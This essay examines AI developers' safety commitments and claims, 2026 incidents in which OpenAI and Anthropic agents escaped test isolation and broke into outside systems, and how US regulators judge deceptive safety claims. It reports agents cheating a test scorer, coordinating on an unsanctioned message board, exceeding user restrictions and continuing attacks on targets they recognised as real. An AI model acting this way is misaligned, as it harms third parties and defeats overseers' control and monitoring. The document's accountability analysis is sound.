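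Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left OpenAI, but the eight are not equally good evidence. OpenAI had reportedly fired two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, and Izmailov had already moved from Superalignment to work on reasoning, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Daniel Kokotajlo's account is stronger evidence. He wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, and said he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company, which few people would do for a complaint they didn't believe.

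Changes of leadership are even weaker evidence, because a company can continue a team's work under a new manager, or keep the manager but give the team too few resources. In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, the head of its Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, to work on reasoning. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later left the role to become an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI said that Madry would still work on safety and that it had put a committee in charge of governance.

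### A late report and a rewritten policy

Google made a smaller promise in the 2023 White House commitments, agreeing to publish a report on every significant new model it released to the public. Finishing the report first can delay a launch while rivals release their own models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 and published the first safety documentation for it about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that documentation would follow.

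The commitment set no deadline, so Google could argue that it had kept its promise, though late. But people were already using the model, and Google alone decided to call the release experimental. If a company can postpone a safety report by relabeling a launch, people have to decide whether to use the model without the report. Google did publish after a short delay, so this was a much less serious failure than closing a team.

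In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. A pause could mean losing customers, researchers and its position at the frontier. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

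Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors. The new condition also removes the promise when keeping it would hurt the developer most. Suppose a developer called Larkfield promises to pause only when it is at least six months ahead of its rival, Dunmore. If Larkfield is a year ahead, it loses little by pausing for three months. If it is only a week ahead, the same pause could drive away its best customers, but the promise no longer applies.

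Still, Anthropic changed its policy openly, and critics compared the two versions. Unlike a silent breach, an open change gives customers and staff a chance to leave and lawmakers a reason to stop counting on the promise.

However, openness doesn't restore the value of the original pledge. If a company can rewrite a promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient, people can learn from the promise only what the company intends today. A required delay would help. If Larkfield had to wait a year before weakening its policy, the old safeguards would still apply to the models it was about to train.

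### Pauses and a shelved release

Developers have also accepted delays for safety. On 18 August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. After another incident in September, it said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models.

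OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to an AFP report in The Standard, it cancelled the release because it considered the model unreliable and found that it often ignored instructions. OpenAI instead launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an update of a different model, at one-fifth of Astra's price. Gray Swan has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI did not abandon the Astra line.

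Shelving a model can be a sound business decision. Suppose Larkfield expects to earn $300 million from a new model, but thinks there is a 25% chance that it will cause an accident costing the company $600 million. The expected loss from an accident is $150 million, which reduces the expected profit to $150 million. If Larkfield can earn $200 million by selling a more reliable model, it should shelve the new one even if it cares only about profit. OpenAI would have given better evidence of its concern for safety by withholding a model that obeyed its users but endangered strangers.

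In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into real organisations during evaluations, so stopping the tests removed an immediate danger. But Anthropic also learned less about what its models could do, so a company that stops testing should not release more capable models until testing resumes.

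The timing helps distinguish some possible reasons for these pauses. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI's August pause came before both steps, so it was not a response to them. But OpenAI could have expected an investigation, and it was already under pressure from the press and Congress. The state investigation had begun by the time OpenAI announced the wider pause and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

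OpenAI would have had a reason to pause even without outside scrutiny. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that swarms of OpenAI's experimental agents broke into the company's infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. If that is true, continuing to train without better controls would have endangered OpenAI itself.

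An earlier decision suggests that the attack and the publicity made a difference. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from twenty House Democrats that cites New York Times reporting. According to the letter, two employees warned OpenAI's executives months before the attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI therefore seems to have faced a similar choice in private and chosen speed. The comparison is imperfect because the executives knew by August that the danger was real, but earlier they had only a warning.

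A company that paused before outsiders knew about a problem would provide better evidence of its priorities. But outsiders would usually learn of such a pause only from the company, and would have to take its word for the reason.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 12 September Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, after Anthropic had announced a similar plan. For OpenAI, the main risk would be leaks, since evaluators with that much access could learn how it designs its models. On 1 October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, after investigating a suspected leak of that kind of information.

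The three wanted OpenAI to preserve *monitorability*, people's ability to follow a model's reasoning. Before it answers, a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, which people can check for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve monitorability. A Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reports that by summer 2026 some AI company staff were discussing models that could reason for longer but write down fewer steps.

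Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist. Balesni and others at OpenAI then wrote a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and that he then showed him a version without company secrets.

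Korbak had a different reason to talk to Greenblatt. He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records. The two messaged each other on OpenAI's Slack and the encrypted app Signal. Korbak had raised concerns within OpenAI that METR wouldn't get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

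On 1 September the news site The Information reported that a new technique made Astra more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", but within weeks the company was looking for the source of the leak. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at two o'clock and fired them.

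The researchers say that OpenAI gave them different reasons:

| | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and reported opening a sensitive email by mistake |

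All three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. According to Scripps News, Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Korbak believed OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor AI agents' thinking.

OpenAI denies this. In a statement that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces, it said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds OpenAI's claim that each had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of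 Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It has not publicly said what information the three mishandled.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's account. Disappearing messages make it impossible to check what someone told an outsider, although Korbak calls them a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. OpenAI also tolerated strong public criticism from the same people. On 10 September Balesni wrote on X that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he could say so. Anthropic, like OpenAI, protects its model designs, and excludes them from what its staff should share with METR.

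OpenAI's vagueness counts against it. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the executive's email in itself, which leaves its objection to her conduct unclear. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for saying so little in public, but those don't explain why it gave the three no written reasons. In a similar earlier dispute, Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential information.

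It is suspicious that all three worked on safety, but less so than it first appears. Suppose 40 of Larkfield's 3,000 employees regularly talk to outside evaluators, and all 40 work on safety. If Larkfield suspects that a secret leaked through an evaluator, a fair investigation will start with those 40, and anyone the company fires will probably be a safety researcher. An investigation meant to get rid of critics would look much the same from outside. The best way to tell the two apart would be to compare how OpenAI treated these three with how it treated other employees who used disappearing messages or mishandled information, but only OpenAI has those records.

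The dismissals can discourage other staff even if they were justified, because nobody outside the investigation knows which conduct to avoid. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership on 8 October, the three asked the company to keep its promise on outside evaluators, preserve monitorability and let its researchers speak openly with the wider safety community. They also wanted clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations.

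An OpenAI research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in an internal memo. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI would have said that whether or not it meant it. He argues that it now needs credible signals, such as ones that require it to give something up, to convince staff that they can safely work with outsiders. Clear rules would be a good start, because employees could cite them if OpenAI objected to a conversation the rules allowed.

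In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and set a deadline of 13 November. They wanted OpenAI to keep the pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

### What became of "employee-like access"

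On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are quite narrow, according to the details that Mowshowitz collected in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
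| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second, broader assessment is not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

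The assessors will have more access than outsiders normally do. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says they may use source code, training data, monitoring records and unfinished versions of models, depending on the assessment. Apollo also has more freedom to publish than it would if OpenAI could simply veto its findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the missing material affects its conclusions.

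This is still much less than an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, which it expects to deepen over time (NPR, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls much of what the assessors can investigate and gives each one different terms. The magazine is not a neutral critic, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but METR had also said that outside researchers would ideally have access comparable to an employee's.

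The dismissals make the restrictions on conversations matter more. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Someone worried about losing their job is unlikely to report a problem that way. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but a request could also reveal who has something to say. After her dismissal, Wang said she worried staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

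California sued OpenAI on the day of the announcement, but the lawsuit can't have prompted the agreements, because OpenAI had said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts. The state's investigation and the White House accord may have influenced the agreements. ITPro writes that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act, but in the sentence ITPro quotes, OpenAI says only that the assessments "support our commitments" under the accord.

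Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI linked the programme to the accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise of 12 September. Unlike Anthropic, which published its weaker policy as a replacement for the old one, OpenAI has not openly withdrawn the words "employee-like access". It calls the current agreements a first phase and plans to give Transluce broader access in early 2027, including information on how test results affect model release decisions. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own safety practices, and Mowshowitz notes that none of the four organisations currently has the job of checking whether it does.

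## What the 2026 incidents showed about claims of control

When an AI model does damage, people can compare what it did with what its developer had published about it. They may find that a claim was false, or that it was true but covered less than readers had assumed. If the developer had made no claim about that model or that danger, it may have been careless, but it wasn't safety-washing.

### The attack on Hugging Face

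In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. It switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and relied on isolation to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the isolation failed. The agents shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face while looking for the test's answers. In a longer technical report, OpenAI adds that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

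An unreleased research model did most of the damage. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, repeated a break-in that other agents had worked out, and copied some private data to a public page.

Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned channel. The agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. About 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

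In its opening statement, which beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces, METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. But the investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant, so their work is a better check on OpenAI's account of the attack than on its account of the warnings in May and June.

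### What OpenAI had said about GPT-5.6

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June with what its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called "our most robust safety stack to date". The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reported that, in testing, Sol and a smaller model had been "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets", meaning well-defended ones. OpenAI repeated the sentence in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July, two days before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

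The claim covered only the GPT-5.6 models and only their performance in tests, though a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had no model capable of such an attack. The research model led the July attack, and a Sol agent that tried to get further into Hugging Face's systems was denied access, so the attack doesn't prove the claim false. Much further down the card, OpenAI had warned that its tests gave only a lower bound on the models' abilities, and that longer runs or "novel interactions" might reveal more. In July the agents ran for a long time and helped one another.

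OpenAI also said that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor, "though absolute rates remain low". It had estimated those rates by simulating its own staff's coding work, so they were a poor guide to what agents would do when stuck on an impossible task. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The agents could also reason for much longer than OpenAI's products allow.

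Low rates can also add up to many incidents. Suppose Larkfield's model does something seriously wrong in one task out of 100,000. If customers give it 10 million tasks a day, that is 100 serious incidents every day.

OpenAI had disclosed the underlying problem in the card, which described how Sol had copied stored login credentials to another machine without permission and run a destructive clean-up on three virtual machines the user hadn't named. Mowshowitz, writing about the preview card in thezvi's *GPT-5.6*, had already concluded that Sol was too willing to "blow past user restrictions". METR had trouble measuring how long a task Sol could complete on its own. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if it counted Sol's shortcuts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Careful readers therefore had fairly good warning before the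 attack, but people who saw only the launch announcement did not.

Forkast also reports the claim that OpenAI had found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. Scheming means secretly working against the developer. The agents in July tried to deceive the automated scorer, but wrote about these attempts openly in their reasoning, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The attack is therefore weak evidence against the claim.

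One statement in the card may have been false. OpenAI wrote that a solution to an ExploitGym task counted only if an AI judge confirmed that the model had used the intended method. In August it said that its internal grader didn't check this. If that grader produced the published scores, they could include solutions that cheated. But OpenAI may have used two versions of the test, since it mentioned 869 tasks in the card and 898 in August. OpenAI could settle the question by saying which grader it used for the card.

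### What OpenAI knew when it published

In late May, a month before the preview, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, the day after the preview, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings.

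Two days after testing resumed, OpenAI published the full system card. It began with the six most important things to know about GPT-5.6, which did not include these events. The events had happened during a test whose results OpenAI reported in the card, and they showed that its agents could get past its controls. OpenAI may have thought them irrelevant, because its account of the June compromise names only the research model.

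OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July alert didn't understand the significance of the message board. If so, the people who wrote the card may not have known about it, in which case the omission was an error. But according to the House Democrats' letter, employees had warned executives months earlier about poor monitoring during tests. Showing an intent to mislead would require evidence that someone who approved the card knew it gave a false impression.

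OpenAI added new test results to the card on 3 August, after the attack, but left the sentence about hardened targets unchanged. That sentence still described the tests accurately. A customer reading it in August would also have wanted to know that Sol had taken part in a real attack.

### Claims made after the attack

OpenAI had made no claim about the research model. The GPT-5.6 cards didn't cover it, and OpenAI had not planned to release it. This leaves a large gap in what the public can learn from system cards, since a developer's most dangerous model may be one it never releases.

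OpenAI first described the model as "pre-release" on 21 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August it called the model "internal-only". "Pre-release" suggests a product that customers will soon use, while "internal-only" suggests an experiment. OpenAI may simply have become more precise as it investigated. But it also disclosed that a different internal model had regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. That model came from the same family as OpenAI's next product, Astra, although OpenAI said its later training differed from Astra's. The term "internal-only" therefore offers limited reassurance about the models OpenAI was preparing to sell.

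One heading in the technical report states that OpenAI conducted evaluations like ExploitGym "in a secure environment", which is false as written because the agents had escaped from that environment. Few readers would be misled, because the text below the heading explains what OpenAI had designed the environment to do, and the rest of the report describes how it failed.

OpenAI's more important claim is that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be true, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from the attack, so the result is weaker evidence that the system would catch an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff had let the test continue after the alert of 27 June.

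OpenAI also reports that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This is a good reason not to assume that customers' versions will behave as the tested ones did, but customers can't work out the remaining risk from the size of the drop alone. If the tendency fell from 20% of runs to 0.2%, there would still be 20 break-ins in every 10,000 runs of the same test. In its technical report, OpenAI describes similar experiments with its coding product as preliminary.

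### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had got into the real systems of three outside organisations across six of 141,006 test runs. In the most serious case, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

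Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Anthropic says neither company knew, so this was an honest error about containment. Anthropic made the statement to the models, and its disclosure cites no earlier public promise that the machines were offline. On that evidence, the incidents contradicted an internal assumption, not a published claim. If Anthropic had described these tests as offline in the system cards for Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5, two of the models involved, that description would also have been false.

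Anthropic then made a new claim, that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. The explanation accounts well for how the models reached the internet, but less well for what they did next:

| Model | Runs | What happened when there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Its reasoning eventually identified the system as real, but it continued the attack |
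| Mythos 5 | 1 | It considered that the internet might be real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In two of the four Opus 4.7 runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, so the false instruction may explain some of its persistence. But only one of the six runs ended because the model recognised a real target and stopped, and by then it had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into a company's application. Anthropic said that the model that stopped was its newest and that the pattern was consistent with progress. It also cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison, which is right, because the models faced different situations.

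Readers could also believe that Anthropic's models had behaved worse than they did. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that Claude "broke out" of its testing environment. Anthropic says that the connection was already open and that no model deliberately tried to escape. The distinction matters to someone judging how well a developer can contain its models, but it mattered little to the organisations that Claude entered.

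### How soon developers told the victims

A developer that discovers a break-in has to decide when to tell the victim. By then it knows something that the victim may not, and disclosure will probably hurt its reputation. The developers' speed varied a great deal:

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three victims | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | From April | 18 June |
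| Developer identified its models' involvement | 20 July | 24 July | By 12 August |
| Developer notified the victim | 20 July | 27 July | 10 September |
| Public learned of it | 21 July | 30 July | 24 September |
| Days from identification to notification | 0 | 3 | At least 29 |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it connected its models to the attack, but Hugging Face had already found the attack on its own. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

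The Medicare breach was much less serious. An OpenAI agent was looking for figures on public spending on medicines when a government statistics website blocked its access to some information, and it found a way in. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The published accounts don't identify the model, so this is another case with no known system card or other earlier claim to compare with its behaviour.

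OpenAI found the breach while reviewing its models' past behaviour. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that documents presented to the Australian parliament show OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August. It told the government on 10 September by emailing a public inbox for tip-offs, and the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI was responsible for the four-week delay before the email and for choosing that inbox, but the government was responsible for some of the later delay.

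Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach at a press conference in New York, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports. He complained to Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it notified the government unacceptable. OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 6 October it admitted that its response had been inadequate. The delay probably harmed OpenAI's reputation more than a prompt report of the same breach would have.

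Checking the facts could reasonably explain a short delay, but OpenAI could have sent a preliminary warning and corrected it later. Its technical report on the Hugging Face attack came out on 26 August, two weeks after OpenAI had logged the Medicare breach. The report covered other organisations that the agents had entered during that attack. The Medicare breach was outside its scope, so the report was not a full account of OpenAI's recent break-ins.

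OpenAI therefore acted quickly when the victim had already raised the alarm but slowly when nobody had noticed. This fits a company protecting its reputation, but a difference in urgency may also explain it, since Hugging Face needed to know quickly which credentials the agents had taken, whereas the Medicare breach had exposed little. Anthropic's case shows that a developer can move quickly even when the victims don't know. It contacted the two organisations it managed to reach three days after identifying the incidents, and neither had detected the activity. Anthropic may have expected questions, though, because OpenAI's disclosure had drawn attention to the subject less than a week earlier.

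### Why counting incidents is misleading

Developers find more incidents when they look for them. Anthropic's incidents dated back to April, but it discovered them only when it searched in July. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through a similar review. Suppose one developer searches 100,000 test runs and reports five break-ins, while another never searches and reports none. The second will look safer, although nobody knows what its models have done.

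The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". But METR documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore unlikely to be the only developers with this problem. The incidents don't show whose models misbehave most often, because companies may differ in how hard they look for misbehavior and how much of it they disclose.

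Public anger over incidents could make the problem worse if developers conclude that it is safer not to look for them. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers carrying out or at least reviewing the investigations. If every developer searched in the same way and, as Anthropic did, published how many runs it had checked, people could compare incident rates instead of relying on headlines.

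## How regulators and courts judge safety claims

Comparing a system card with a later incident can often show that the card gave the wrong impression, but rarely what the company knew when it published the card. Regulators and prosecutors can demand the test logs, drafts and emails that would show this. The United States has no offence called safety-washing, so they have to challenge misleading safety claims under consumer or investor protection laws, or under one of a few new AI statutes.

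### The American test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a company's claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. Florida's courts use almost the same words for that state's own law.

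The FTC doesn't have to prove that a claim misled anyone or that the company meant to mislead. The law can therefore cover honest errors as well as safety-washing. Larkfield published a 95% detection rate because of a scoring bug, and that claim could still count as deceptive. But a regulator would have little reason to sue over a figure that the company corrected within a week.

If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. Suppose Larkfield advertises its model as "independently tested for safety", but the testers looked only for insults and swearing. Many customers would reasonably assume that the testers had also looked for dangerous advice, so Larkfield couldn't defend itself by saying it meant only insults and swearing. A company isn't liable for every foolish reading, such as the FTC's example that a few people may think all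 Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

The FTC judges an advertisement as a whole, from the viewpoint of the people it targets. An accurate sentence in the text may not correct a misleading headline, because many people read only the headline. A caveat on page 40 of a system card is therefore a weak defence of a bold safety claim in a launch announcement. The caveat is a better defence if the announcement was aimed at security engineers, because the FTC judges claims aimed at a well-educated group by what that group knows.

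Omissions are harder to judge, because the FTC doesn't require companies to tell consumers everything that would help them. If Larkfield advertises that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, it must also disclose that the model answers half of them when they are reworded, because omitting this makes the 99% figure misleading. If Larkfield made no claim about refusals, it might not have to publish either figure, unless the model were so hazardous that selling it without a warning would itself be deceptive.

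Materiality is usually the easy part, because the FTC presumes that consumers care about health and safety.

### Measurable claims and vague praise

The FTC's policy on advertising substantiation also requires companies to have a "reasonable basis" for every objective claim before they publish it. What counts as reasonable depends partly on how much harm a false claim would do, what the evidence would cost and what experts in the field expect. A company that advertises that "tests prove" something must have tests that prove it. Evidence gathered afterwards doesn't excuse the company, although the FTC may decide not to sue over a claim that turns out to be true. For claims about safety features, the standard in the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* is competent and reliable scientific evidence.

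Under this rule, a regulator only has to prove that the developer had too little evidence when it called a model safe, which is easier than proving that the model is dangerous. But experts would have to agree on how much evidence is enough, and AI evaluators often disagree about this.

The rule doesn't cover *puffery*, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that ordinary consumers don't take it seriously. The law firm Kelley Drye, in Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, tells advertisers to begin by working out which type of claim they are making. For Larkfield, the answers might look like this:

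| What Larkfield says | How a regulator would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| "We care deeply about safety" | As puffery or opinion, which is deceptive only if Larkfield doesn't honestly hold it |
| "Our safest model yet" | As puffery by itself, but perhaps as a factual comparison if it appears above a chart of test scores |
| "Refuses 99% of requests for help with weapons" | As an objective claim, for which Larkfield needs evidence |
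| "Independent experts confirmed that it is safe" | As an objective claim, for which Larkfield needs the experts and their confirmation |

Praise can count as a claim in some contexts. A company that sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" argued that this was puffery. The FTC disagreed because the phrase made the company's other exaggerated claims more believable.

Even so, the distinction gives developers a reason to be vague. A cautious lawyer would more readily approve "we care deeply about safety" than the 99% figure, although customers can check only the figure.

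### The hospital software case

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is false information that an AI system states confidently.

This was an objective claim about safety, made to hospitals that might rely on it when treating patients, so it easily meets the materiality test. It is harder to judge whether Pieces had enough evidence for the claim, because confirming a very low error rate requires a very large sample. To be 95% confident that severe errors affect fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, doctors would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. If they found one, they would have to check about 474,000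 in total without finding another.

The rate also depends on what the company counts. If each summary contains 20 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements is one per 5,000 summaries, which would sound much worse to a hospital. The rate also depends on which errors count as severe. A company could publish an accurate figure that misleads buyers who assume different definitions.

The Texas Attorney General announced that investigators had found deceptive claims, but called the figures "likely inaccurate" and said they "may have deceived" hospitals. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said the state's press release misrepresented the agreement.

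Texas's settlement with Pieces imposed no penalties, although state law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully for five years, but Texas can release it from that obligation after one year. No court ruled on the dispute, so the case doesn't establish that Pieces' figure was false, but it is good evidence that a precise safety figure can attract a prosecutor.

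### What Florida calls deceptive

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over the safety of its products. It also sued Sam Altman personally. The suit has ten counts, according to International Business Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, and several concern negligence or defective design. Those could succeed even if OpenAI had never said a word about safety. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes or describes several statements that bear on deception, and some of them are much better targets than others:

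| Statement by OpenAI, according to Florida | How well it suits a deception claim |
|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Poorly, since Florida would have to show that OpenAI didn't mean it |
| ChatGPT is safe for teenagers | Well, since it concerns a particular group and Florida can test it |
| ChatGPT's agent "notably surpasses human performance" on data science tasks | Well, but this is a claim about ability |
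| GPT-5 is a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Uncertain, since it sounds like puffery but could encourage people to trust medical advice |
| ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing | Uncertain, since much depends on what "adequate" means |

Florida's list of deceptive claims doesn't include the wording of OpenAI's promise of adequate testing. To win on this point, Florida would need to show what OpenAI told people about its tests and how the real tests differed.

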